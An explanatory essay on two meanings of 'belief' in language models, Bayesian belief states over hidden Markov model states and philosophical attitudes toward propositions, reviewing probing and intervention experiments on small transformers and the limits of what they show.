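# Two senses of "belief" in language models: posteriors over hidden states and attitudes toward propositions

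## Two things called belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers who study these models often say that a model believes something, or that it updates its beliefs as more text comes in. They use "belief" in two senses. In computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on predicting chaotic systems, a belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that produced the data, and it changes with every new symbol. In philosophy and everyday speech, a belief is an attitude of taking something to be true, for instance that Paris is in France.

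Both senses are in current use. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses "implicit belief state" to mean a distribution over the structures that could plausibly underlie a prompt, which the model's internal activity represents in compressed form. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers an unknown yes-or-no fact and posits a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the answer is yes, to explain the model's answers and choices. Evidence that a network tracks a distribution over hidden states does not by itself show what, if anything, the network takes to be true, and evidence of what it takes to be true does not by itself show that it tracks such a distribution.

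### Transformers, probes and interventions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The model's probabilities for the next token depend only on the last layer's vector at the last token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". Any information relevant to the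 answer has to reach the vector for "in", and a good model then gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

In pre-training, developers feed the model the start of a real passage and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and they repeat this step an enormous number of times. Most then fine-tune the model, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Neither stage labels internal vectors with terms such as "belief", so researchers have to search for beliefs in these vectors, usually with a linear probe. For each of many inputs, they record the residual-stream vector *a* and the quantity *b* that they hope to find in it. They then fit a matrix *W* and a constant vector *c* so that *Wa* + *c* comes as close to *b* as possible.

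A probe that still works on fresh inputs shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations. The network may still not use it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of interpretability methods. To test for use, researchers overwrite, delete or shift an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Chalmers (2025) gives an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and fitted probes that recovered which squares held black or white tiles. When researchers change the activations for one square from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network makes moves that suit the altered board.

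### A posterior over hidden states

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) introduces belief states with two coins. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one with equal chance, then keeps flipping it out of sight and calls out only the results. After each flip, an observer who knows this setup can calculate the probability that the coin is A. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each coin's prior probability by the probability that it would produce the results so far, then divides each product by their sum.

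Take heads, heads, tails. Coin A produces that run with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and coin B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

P(A | heads, heads, tails) = 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

This posterior, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, is the belief state after three flips. The probability of A was 0.8 after the first heads, 0.94 after the second, and 0.8 again after the tails. The belief state differs from a forecast of the next flip, which averages the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by the posterior: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

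So far the hidden fact never changes, and the order of the flips makes no difference. If the person now swaps the coins with probability 0.1 after every flip, the hidden fact can change, and old results count for less than recent ones. The standard description of such a process is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a visible token and either moves to another state or stays put, with fixed probabilities. For each token *x* there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits *x* and ends up in state *j*. For the swapping coins, the entries are as follows.

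| Coin in use | Heads, then A | Heads, then B | Tails, then A | Tails, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The two "heads" columns make up T(heads), and the two "tails" columns make up T(tails). The entry 0.72, for example, is the 0.8 chance that coin A lands heads times the 0.9 chance that nobody then swaps it.

Write the belief state as a row vector η, here the probability of A followed by the probability of B. When token *x* arrives, the new belief state is

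η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator simply adds up the entries of the numerator. This is the update rule that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use, and it is Bayes' rule again: η is the prior, T(x) supplies the likelihood and moves the hidden state along, and the denominator normalises. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a first heads gives a numerator of (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26). A second heads takes the probability of A to 0.84. Tails then brings it down to 0.55. The same three flips that put A at 0.8 when the coin could not change now barely favour it. Had the tails come first, the observer would have finished at 0.77.

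The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to token *x* just before it arrived, so the belief state and the matrices together determine the whole next-token distribution. That distribution does not generally determine the belief state. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, with one hidden state for each of the three phases. An observer who has seen nothing, and gives each phase a probability of one third, expects a 0 next with probability one half. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next, and so also expects a 0 with probability one half. But only the second observer knows that a 0 is certain to follow the random bit.

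A belief state belongs to an ideal observer who knows the HMM and makes no arithmetical mistakes. To test whether a trained network contains anything like it, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on HMM output and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief states. Computational mechanics calls these states, together with their updates, the mixed-state presentation of the process.

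The hidden state can be anything about the source that affects what it emits. Ray and colleagues give the example of the opening "Do not make", which would continue differently in a Reddit comment than in an instruction manual. Each further word shifts probability between the possible sources, much as each flip shifts it between the coins. Each source may also have further hidden states to track.

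### An attitude toward a proposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the philosophical sense of belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they regard something as true. The thing they regard as true is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. People can also take other attitudes toward a proposition. One person may doubt that New York City will exist in four hundred years, while another hopes it will.

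Chalmers argues that anyone interpreting an AI system needs to know its attitude toward a proposition as well as the proposition itself. A system might represent the same proposition, that a war has broken out, because it believes this has happened, because a war is its goal, or because it is supposing there is a war to work out what would follow. These attitudes have very different consequences for people.

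Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from other attitudes, such as desires and suppositions, partly by their role in action and reasoning. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Merely supposing for the sake of argument that there is beer in the fridge would not normally send her there. Beliefs also differ in how they can go wrong. If someone wants it to be sunny and it rains, the desire is frustrated but not mistaken, whereas a belief that it is sunny would be mistaken. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts belief with imagination in the same way. There is nothing wrong with imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant when one is not, but believing it is an error. Philosophers disagree about how to turn these observations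 into a theory, and in particular about whether a believer needs inner representations or only the right pattern of behaviour.

Belief in a proposition also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One standard way to interpret credences is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is.

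A high credence may not amount to a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with a ticket in a fair lottery whose credence in losing is 0.9999. Some people's intuition is that this person treats the outcome as open, yet flatly believes less certain things, such as that a son is at school. Philosophers have not settled how credence and belief relate. Even if a genuine credence close to 1 were decoded from a language model's activations, there would be some room for argument about whether the model believes the proposition outright.

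The distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs bears on where to look in a network. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, in the sense that the belief is stored and ready for use. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and call it occurrent while it is active in someone's thinking. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A belief state over hidden states belongs with the activations, since it changes at every token. Whatever a network has learned about the process itself, such as the fact that coin A lands heads 80% of the time, would have to be in the weights. That fact is a good candidate for a dispositional belief, but it is a fixed assumption of the update rule and not part of any belief state.

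### Why the two are easy to confuse

In the coin game the two senses nearly coincide. "Coin A is in use" is a proposition, and the posterior assigns it a number between 0 and 1 that changes with the evidence exactly as a careful reasoner's credence should. A person who had seen heads, heads, tails would, on reflection, have a credence of 0.8 in it and would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the proposition is true.

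The technical literature relies on the closeness of the two senses. Ray and colleagues describe the observer's posterior as sharpening into "a strong belief about the world", and Shai and colleagues write that pretrained models must learn to update "their beliefs about the hidden state of the world". The first phrase is accurate for a human observer of coin flips, because the hidden state is a fact about the world and a human can have beliefs about it. The second phrase applies the same vocabulary to a network, which requires an argument.

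Replacing the human observer with a mechanical counter shows why. If nobody swaps the coins, each heads multiplies the odds in favour of A by four and each tails divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. A counter that goes up for heads and down for tails therefore holds all the information the flips give about which coin is in use, and a simple formula converts its reading into the correct posterior. Hardly anyone would say that the counter believes that coin A is in use. Hofweber and colleagues make the same point with animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it.

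A transformer is much more complicated than a counter, and it may well use its internal states in ways that no counter does. But an argument for propositional belief would have to show that it does, and a good match between a decoded number and the correct posterior is not enough to show this.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Five questions bring out where a belief state and a propositional belief can come apart.

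1. What is the uncertainty about?
2. Who fixed the list of possibilities, the analyst or the network?
3. Does the state answer to what is true or to what text comes next?
4. Does it guide anything beyond prediction?
5. Does it extend to negations and combinations of sentences?

Few experiments bear on all five, and each should count only toward the ones it settles. For example, an experiment with coin-like data can establish what a network's uncertainty is about without showing anything about how a model of English handles the word "not".

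The two senses of belief can differ in subject matter. For ordinary text, the hidden states are features of the source, such as the kind of document, the speaker or the point that a sentence has reached. A network could be almost certain that a passage comes from an instruction manual without being certain that the instructions are correct. Sometimes, though, the source depends on the fact of interest. The entries in an honest weather diary depend on whether it rained, so a distribution over the hidden states behind the diary could include a probability of rain. Whether the source depends on the fact has to be checked case by case.

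Some narrowing of the list of possibilities is normal even in human belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, with context determining which features of a world matter. In its example, Sophia wants to know who will be the next mayor of Vienna and does not care whether the winner is left-handed, so the list reflects her own interests. In an HMM experiment, the analyst writes the list, and a different list can yield a different posterior from the same data. Suppose an observer thinks the coin came from a bag in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a version of a problem that Ray and colleagues credit Laplace with solving in 1774. After heads, heads, tails, this observer gives the next heads a probability of 0.6, while the two-coin observer gives it 0.68. Neither has made a mistake, but a distribution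 over every possible bias does not single out "coin A is in use". A probe that recovers the analyst's posterior is therefore weak evidence that the network divides up the possibilities as the analyst does. Ray and colleagues note that many other encodings are conceivable, and that the one they predict depends on assumptions about linear updating and linear readout.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model trained to predict text, rather than to represent the truth, can have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a pre-trained model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that any of these states are beliefs. The states serve to get the next-token probabilities right, so an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it served that purpose better. They add that fine-tuning can change this, since human raters may reward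 truthfulness. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a blunter version of the worry, that a system that only predicts sequences cannot really know anything. They point out that the objective of a process does not settle how the process achieves it. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss what a state tracks, while Hofweber and colleagues discuss what would count as the state going wrong. Under either position, experiments can separate truth from likelihood only by using text where the two differ. "The capital of France is" does not work because "Paris" is both the true and the likely continuation.

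It is harder to tell whether a belief guides a language model's actions, because everything the model does comes out as tokens. Still, predicting how a passage continues is different from choosing a flight for someone. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied models that must infer a user's preferences and choose among flights. In the fine-tuned models, probes could decode the prior and posterior over those preferences from around layers 15 to 25 onward. But the accuracy of the decoded beliefs had no significant effect on how close the models' choices came to the ideal policy, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine from probes whether the belief played any causal part in the models' predictions.

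Propositions also have logical structure. If P and Q are propositions, then so are "not P", "P and Q" and "P or Q", and coherent credences must respect these relations. For example, a credence of 0.8 in "coin A is in use" requires a credence of 0.2 in its negation. A belief state meets this requirement automatically for propositions about its own list of hidden states, because the probability of any set of states is the sum of its members' probabilities. But it assigns no probability to propositions that go beyond the list, such as "coin A is in use and it is raining". Even in the game with swaps, the belief state alone does not determine the probability that someone swapped the coins after the first flip, because it covers only which coin is in use now.

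People can combine concepts into beliefs much more freely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Belief*, someone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly make coherence one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement more or less fully. By the coherence standard, a probe that separates plain true sentences from plain false ones, but gets them the wrong way round when "not" is added, has probably found something other than what the model takes to be true.

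## Small transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Computational mechanics grew out of chaos theory, which showed that exact laws do not guarantee good forecasts, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow until they make the prediction useless. Physicists then asked how well anyone could possibly predict such a system, and how much of its past they would have to remember. The physicist Paul Riechers told Filan, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that the name "computational mechanics" contrasts the field with statistical mechanics, which explains the properties of matter by how random its parts are but takes a static view of them.

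An observer could make predictions by remembering the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The theory's solution is to merge histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, which loses nothing for prediction. An observer who knows the HMM behind the data can do this by keeping only the belief state that each history leads to. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025), which calls belief states "mixed states", notes that many strings can lead to the same one.

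The mixed-state presentation is an HMM whose hidden states are the belief states that the observer could reach, with an arrow from one to another for each token that leads there. The probability on each arrow is the probability the observer gave that token just before seeing it. This new HMM produces the same strings with the same probabilities as the original, but it usually has more states because a predictor has to track its uncertainty about the original's hidden state, which a generator doesn't need to do.

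### The Zero-One-Random process by hand

Shai and colleagues use the name Zero-One-Random for a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It is small enough to work through on paper. Its three hidden states, S0, S1 and SR, are named after what the process emits next. From S0, it emits 0 and moves to S1; from S1, it emits 1 and moves to SR; and from SR, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

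An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The process cannot have been in S0, which only emits 0. The probability that it was in S1, emitted 1 and is now in SR is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The probability that it was in SR, emitted a random bit that came up 1 and is now in S0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0.

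Suppose a 0 comes next. SR emits a 0 with probability 1/2 and moves to S0, so this path has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. S0 always emits a 0 and moves to S1, so that path also has probability 1/3. The observer now assigns probability 1/2 to each of S0 and S1. If a 1 follows, only S1 could have emitted it, so the process must now be in SR. From then on the observer always knows the state, because each state leads to only one other.

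| Seen so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as at the start, but the token after it has only a one in four chance of being 0. If the next token is 0, a 1 is certain to follow, and if it is 1, a random bit follows.

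This process has three hidden states, but predicting it without knowing the starting state requires the seven states of its full mixed-state presentation. In three of the seven, the hidden state is known with certainty. The other four are the belief states at the start, after 0, after 1, and after the sequence 1, 0.

Riechers cites a corollary that Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield published in 2001. In modern terms, a system that predicts the next token as well as possible must also predict the entire future as well as possible. If it discards a difference between two histories because that difference doesn't affect the next token, its predictions will be worse than they could have been when the difference affects a later one. But the corollary covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single internal state forward, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier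 tokens. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state emits a different token most often, so the states can share the tokens' names. At every step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075.

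An observer of Mess3 is never certain of the hidden state. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states, seeing token A raises the probability of state A to 0.85, and seeing a second A raises it to 0.97. If the second token is B instead, the probabilities are about 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. Since the three always sum to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token shrinks the whole triangle of possible belief states and pushes it towards one corner. The set of reachable belief states is therefore a fractal, made of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which is made of three smaller copies in turn.

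The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 strings had a residual stream of 64 numbers per token. They ran every possible input through it and used ordinary linear regression to map the final layer's 64 numbers to the three probabilities of the correct belief state. A plot of this map's output showed the fractal.

The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error hardly changed. They also shuffled the targets, pairing each input with the belief state of another input. The targets still formed the same fractal, but the regression now mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which shows that regression does not produce the fractal from just any 64-dimensional data.

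Before the paper came out, Shai posted the result on an online forum, and one reader objected that the fractal was largely an artifact of how the data was displayed. Shai replied that they had chosen Mess3 because its belief states form a fractal, which made the prediction demanding, and that a single linear projection of the residual stream produces the picture with no further processing. The reader withdrew the objection. Others in the discussion made a milder point that still holds, which is that anything that tracks the hidden state of Mess3 by Bayes' rule will trace this fractal. The picture establishes only that the three probabilities are linearly encoded in the activations, precisely enough for the fine detail to show.

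In Mess3, a linear probe cannot distinguish a network that encodes the belief state from one that encodes only its next-token forecast, because each is a linear function of the other. If the current probability of state A is *p*, the process will be in A after its next move with probability 0.05 + 0.85*p*. Given the emission probabilities, the chance that the next token is A is then about 0.114 + 0.659*p*. The same formula holds for B and C. A network that encoded only its forecast would therefore yield the same fractal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes this limitation, and also reports decoding belief states from six ready-made language models prompted with HMM strings.

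A probe can decode belief states accurately even from an untrained transformer, so high decoding accuracy is not reliable evidence of learning. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens, then fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained transformer of identical design. For the HMM whose tokens gave the clearest evidence about its state, the average KL divergence between the decoded and correct belief states (zero is a perfect match) was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for the untrained one, and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four tokens and used no network. A network with random weights still carries scrambled information about recent tokens in its activations, and for many simple processes this is nearly enough to work out the belief state. The improvement over training that Shai and colleagues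 reported is therefore better evidence of learning than the quality of the final fit.

### Separating belief states from forecasts

To test whether a transformer represents more than its next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues used Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. RRXOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and then starts again. Any two of its bits are uncorrelated, so an observer has to combine several tokens to work out where in the cycle the process is.

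For a network trained on RRXOR, the regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the activations from all the layers joined into one vector. The failure at the final layer fits the theory, because by that point the network only has to output the next-token distribution and can drop distinctions that do not affect it.

For each pair of belief states, they then measured the distance between the two in the network's decoded representation, between the correct belief states, and between the next-token distributions. The distances in the representation matched those between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The R² was only 0.31 for the distances between next-token distributions.

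The 0.95 adds little independent evidence, because the representation came from a regression fitted to the belief states, and a good fit more or less guarantees a good match in distances. The more important result is that a good fit was possible, which it would not have been if the activations held only next-token forecasts. The fit also improved as the network's loss fell, so it does not come only from the raw record of recent tokens.

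The theory does not require the encoding to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They found by experiment that ordinary training leads to a linear encoding.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

The update rule is recursive and computes each belief state from the one before, whereas a transformer's attention gathers information from all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 handle this difference.

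They found that attention adds up separate corrections. In effect, it starts from the probabilities an observer would have with no evidence. For each earlier token, it then adds the change that token would have made if the observer had seen only that token. The corrections shrink with distance. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, a token *n* places back gets a weight proportional to (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, whatever the token is. The hidden state's dependence on earlier states decays at the same rate.

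Adding corrections can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. In one of their settings, *x* is 0.15 and each state emits its favoured token with probability 0.6. After a single A, both methods give state A a probability of 0.6. After two, the sum of corrections gives 0.75 and Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 but the correct probability levels off at 0.82, because Bayes' rule gives less weight to evidence that repeats what the observer already expects. Plotted in the triangle, the sums form a fractal with a different shape from the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues found this fractal in the activations just after attention. The feed-forward network then stretches and compresses it into something close to the correct belief states.

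Their account also predicted that a single attention head would not be enough when *x* is greater than 1/3. The factor 1 − 3*x* is then negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign from one token to the next, but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head did learn an incomplete version of the belief states and predicted less well. Those with two heads learned the full pattern, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

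This is the most detailed evidence that such networks compute belief states, since the researchers derived the attention pattern from the HMM and then found it in the weights. It also shows that "the model updates its beliefs" is a loose description, because at each token the network rebuilds roughly the right posterior from the earlier tokens instead of revising the previous one. The formula matched the activations closely when states emitted their favoured token with probability 0.2 to 0.6, but diverged from them outside that range.

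### Several hidden processes at once

A belief state over all the hidden states behind ordinary data would be impossibly large. Five independent processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a distribution over them takes 242 numbers. But if learning about one process would not change an observer's beliefs about the others, five separate distributions contain the same information and take only two numbers each, or ten in all.

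In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which version a transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel, three of them Mess3 and two of a more general type, and gave each combination of outputs its own token, for 432 tokens. Nothing in the input indicated that each token stood for five symbols. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. By the end it took 11, and the parts of the activations that tracked different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions.

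The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens were replaced, the probabilities for the five processes come to depend on one another, and five separate distributions no longer hold all the useful information. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks still settled on about ten dimensions, as if the processes were independent. Where the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

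In all five processes, belief states and forecasts of the next symbol match one to one. The researchers say so, since they were asking how a network arranges predictive information, not whether it holds more than a forecast. Their result would look the same if the network kept five separate forecasts. It therefore doesn't show that the network has separate beliefs about separate subjects, which would bring the technical sense of "belief" closer to the everyday one.

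### Changing the belief state

Shai and colleagues (2024) said they had not tested whether networks use the belief states that regression finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same Mess3 network. They fitted the usual regression and confirmed that it decoded the belief states almost perfectly. They then shifted the activations along the directions the regression had found to move the decoded belief state to a chosen point in the triangle, but the network's output barely changed.

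The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along any one of the main axes of variation in the activations, the weight is

*w* = cov / (var + λ/*n*),

where cov is the covariance with the target, var is the variance of the activations along that axis, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. An axis along which the activations hardly vary then has a tiny denominator, and even a faint correlation with the target earns it an enormous weight. In this network, a single axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ took more than 90% of the total squared weight. It carries information about the belief state, but the network makes no use of it.

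With a suitable penalty, the regression found directions that steered the output. The decoding error was about 40 times larger than before, but the gap between the steered output and the correct prediction was about 110 times smaller. A method that ignores decoding and searches directly for directions that affect the output gave a fairly similar result. So the network does use something very like a belief state. But the fractal is visibly distorted in the directions the network uses, and the near-perfect version depends on activity that has no effect on its predictions.

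Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, changed one belief state while leaving another alone. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents. Each agent is a small random process with hidden states, and its next move depends partly on the other agent's latest symbol. An ideal observer keeps one belief state for each agent. Probes recovered both, although in one arrangement their R² was already at least 0.83 before training, compared with at least 0.998 afterwards.

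To avoid the problem that Emneby and colleagues describe, they fitted their map in the opposite direction, from belief states to activations, which told them how the final layer's vector changes when one agent's belief state changes. They swapped that agent's belief state for one from an unrelated sequence by adding the corresponding change to the vector, then let the network finish its computation. They compared the result with what an ideal observer would predict with that belief state swapped and the other unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap, in KL divergence, between the network's original output and this prediction. When they moved the belief state only part of the way, the output followed the Bayesian prediction for the intermediate point, which suggests that the network has learned the general relation between belief states and predictions rather than just memorised cases.

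The edits closed more than 96% of the gap in every loop except those where one agent was a two-state process called sns. In the loops with sns, three of the four edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. The fourth pushed the output further from the target than no edit at all, for a score of −41%. This was partly because the edit disturbed the encoding of the other agent, and removing the overlap raised the score to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these cases fail.

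These interventions show that, in most of the processes tested, the network's prediction depends on the encoded belief state in the way that Bayes' rule requires, which decoding could not establish. They provide less evidence for distinguishing a belief state from a forecast. Ehrlich and colleagues edited activations at the final layer, where only a normalisation step and the conversion into token probabilities remain. Activations there at one token do not affect how the network processes later tokens, so an edit can change only the immediate forecast. Emneby and colleagues also intervened at the end of the network, and they used Mess3, for which the belief state and forecast are interchangeable.

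The evidence that transformers keep more than a next-token forecast therefore still comes from decoding, mainly on RRXOR. A stronger test would edit an earlier layer so that the forecast for the next token stays the same but later forecasts change. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, the edit could replace the belief state after 1, 0 with the one after 1, 0, 1. The network should still give even odds for the next bit, but its probability that the bit after that is 0 should rise from 1/4 to 1.

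### Prediction without propositions

If a transformer passed that test as well, one could describe it as certain of a proposition, that the process is in SR. One could also say, more modestly, that its activations encode how likely each possible continuation is. The two descriptions are hard to distinguish for the processes in this section, because a belief state determines the probability of every future string, and being in SR consists only of emitting a random bit and then moving to S0. The hidden state has no other effects that the network could be right or wrong about.

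A small transformer trained on HMM strings uses its belief state only to output next-token probabilities, so none of these experiments could have revealed a difference between accepting that the process is in state SR and merely supposing it.

The mechanical counter in the coin game showed that matching the correct posterior is not enough for propositional belief. The mixed-state presentation of Zero-One-Random shows that responding correctly to interventions is not enough either. It can be built as a machine with seven internal states that follows the arrows between them as tokens arrive and looks up its forecast in a table with seven rows. The arrows and the table explain everything the machine does, yet changing its internal state by hand would shift its next forecast, and all its later ones, exactly as Bayes' rule says, which is more than the interventions on transformers have shown so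 far.

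## When the same data has more than one hidden description

The simplest HMM for a fair coin has one hidden state, which emits heads or tails with equal probability. An analyst could also use two hidden states, Left and Right. Each emits heads or tails with equal probability, and the next state is Left or Right with equal probability. The two HMMs produce exactly the same data. With the one-state HMM, the observer is uncertain only about future flips, but with the two-state HMM the observer also has a belief state, which always assigns one half to each hidden state.

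Suppose instead that heads always sends the process to Left and tails to Right. The data are still fair coin flips, but the observer is now certain of the hidden state after every flip. A linear probe could find what looks like knowledge of that state in almost any transformer that reads the flips, because the activations at each token carry information about which token it is. This information would not help the network predict later flips.

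*Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) notes that an HMM with more states can generate the same observations, and Shai told Filan that infinitely many HMMs can generate a given data set. In computational mechanics, these HMMs are different presentations of one process. In the experiments on small transformers, researchers chose one presentation, calculated its belief states and looked for them in the network. Many other presentations fit the data equally well, so it is not obvious that the activations are about the hidden states of the chosen one.

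### Changing the basis

Choosing between equally small descriptions is harder than removing states that make no difference. In the game with swapped coins, the hidden state was the coin in the person's hand after any swap, which produces the next result. An analyst could instead take the hidden state to be the coin that produced the latest result, with any swap coming just before a flip. This is also a two-state HMM, and it gives every string of results the same probability as the first one does. After a single heads, the probability that coin A produced it is 0.8, while the probability that coin A will produce the next result is 0.74.

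These two descriptions belong to an infinite family. An HMM gives a string *w* the probability ηT(w)**1**, where η is the starting belief state and T(w) is the product of the matrices for the string's tokens in order. Take any invertible matrix S, and replace η with ηS, each T(x) with S⁻¹T(x)S, and **1** with S⁻¹**1**. For two tokens, the probability becomes

ηS · S⁻¹T(x₁)S · S⁻¹T(x₂)S · S⁻¹**1** = ηT(x₁)T(x₂)**1**,

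because each S cancels the S⁻¹ next to it. The same happens for strings of any length. Monràs and Winter (2014), in *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes*, call descriptions related in this way isomorphic.

For the coins, the S that converts "next coin" into "latest coin" has 1.125 on its diagonal and −0.125 elsewhere, and the result is another HMM. Many other choices of S do not give an HMM. If the rows of S are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the belief state (*p*, 1 − *p*) becomes (1, 2*p* − 1). The second entry is the probability of coin A minus that of coin B. After a single tails it is −0.48, so it cannot be a probability. The new matrix for tails also has negative entries, but the formula still gives the right probability for every string.

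| Seen so far | Probability that A comes next | Probability that A produced the latest result | A's lead over B for the next flip | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| tails | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.36 |

Each column of numbers in this table is a linear function of every other, so a linear probe for one can be converted into a probe for any other. Linear decodability alone therefore cannot show that a network assigns probabilities to the coins. Interventions do not help either, because changing the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.7 is the same edit to the activations as changing A's lead from −0.4 to 0.4.

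### Processes with no finite list of hidden states

A generalised HMM keeps the formula ηT(w)**1** but drops the requirement that the entries of η and the matrices be probabilities. The formula only has to give each string a nonnegative probability. Shai and colleagues call the model's state after a string the predictive vector. For an ordinary HMM, this is the belief state. In general, it need not be a distribution over hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every future.

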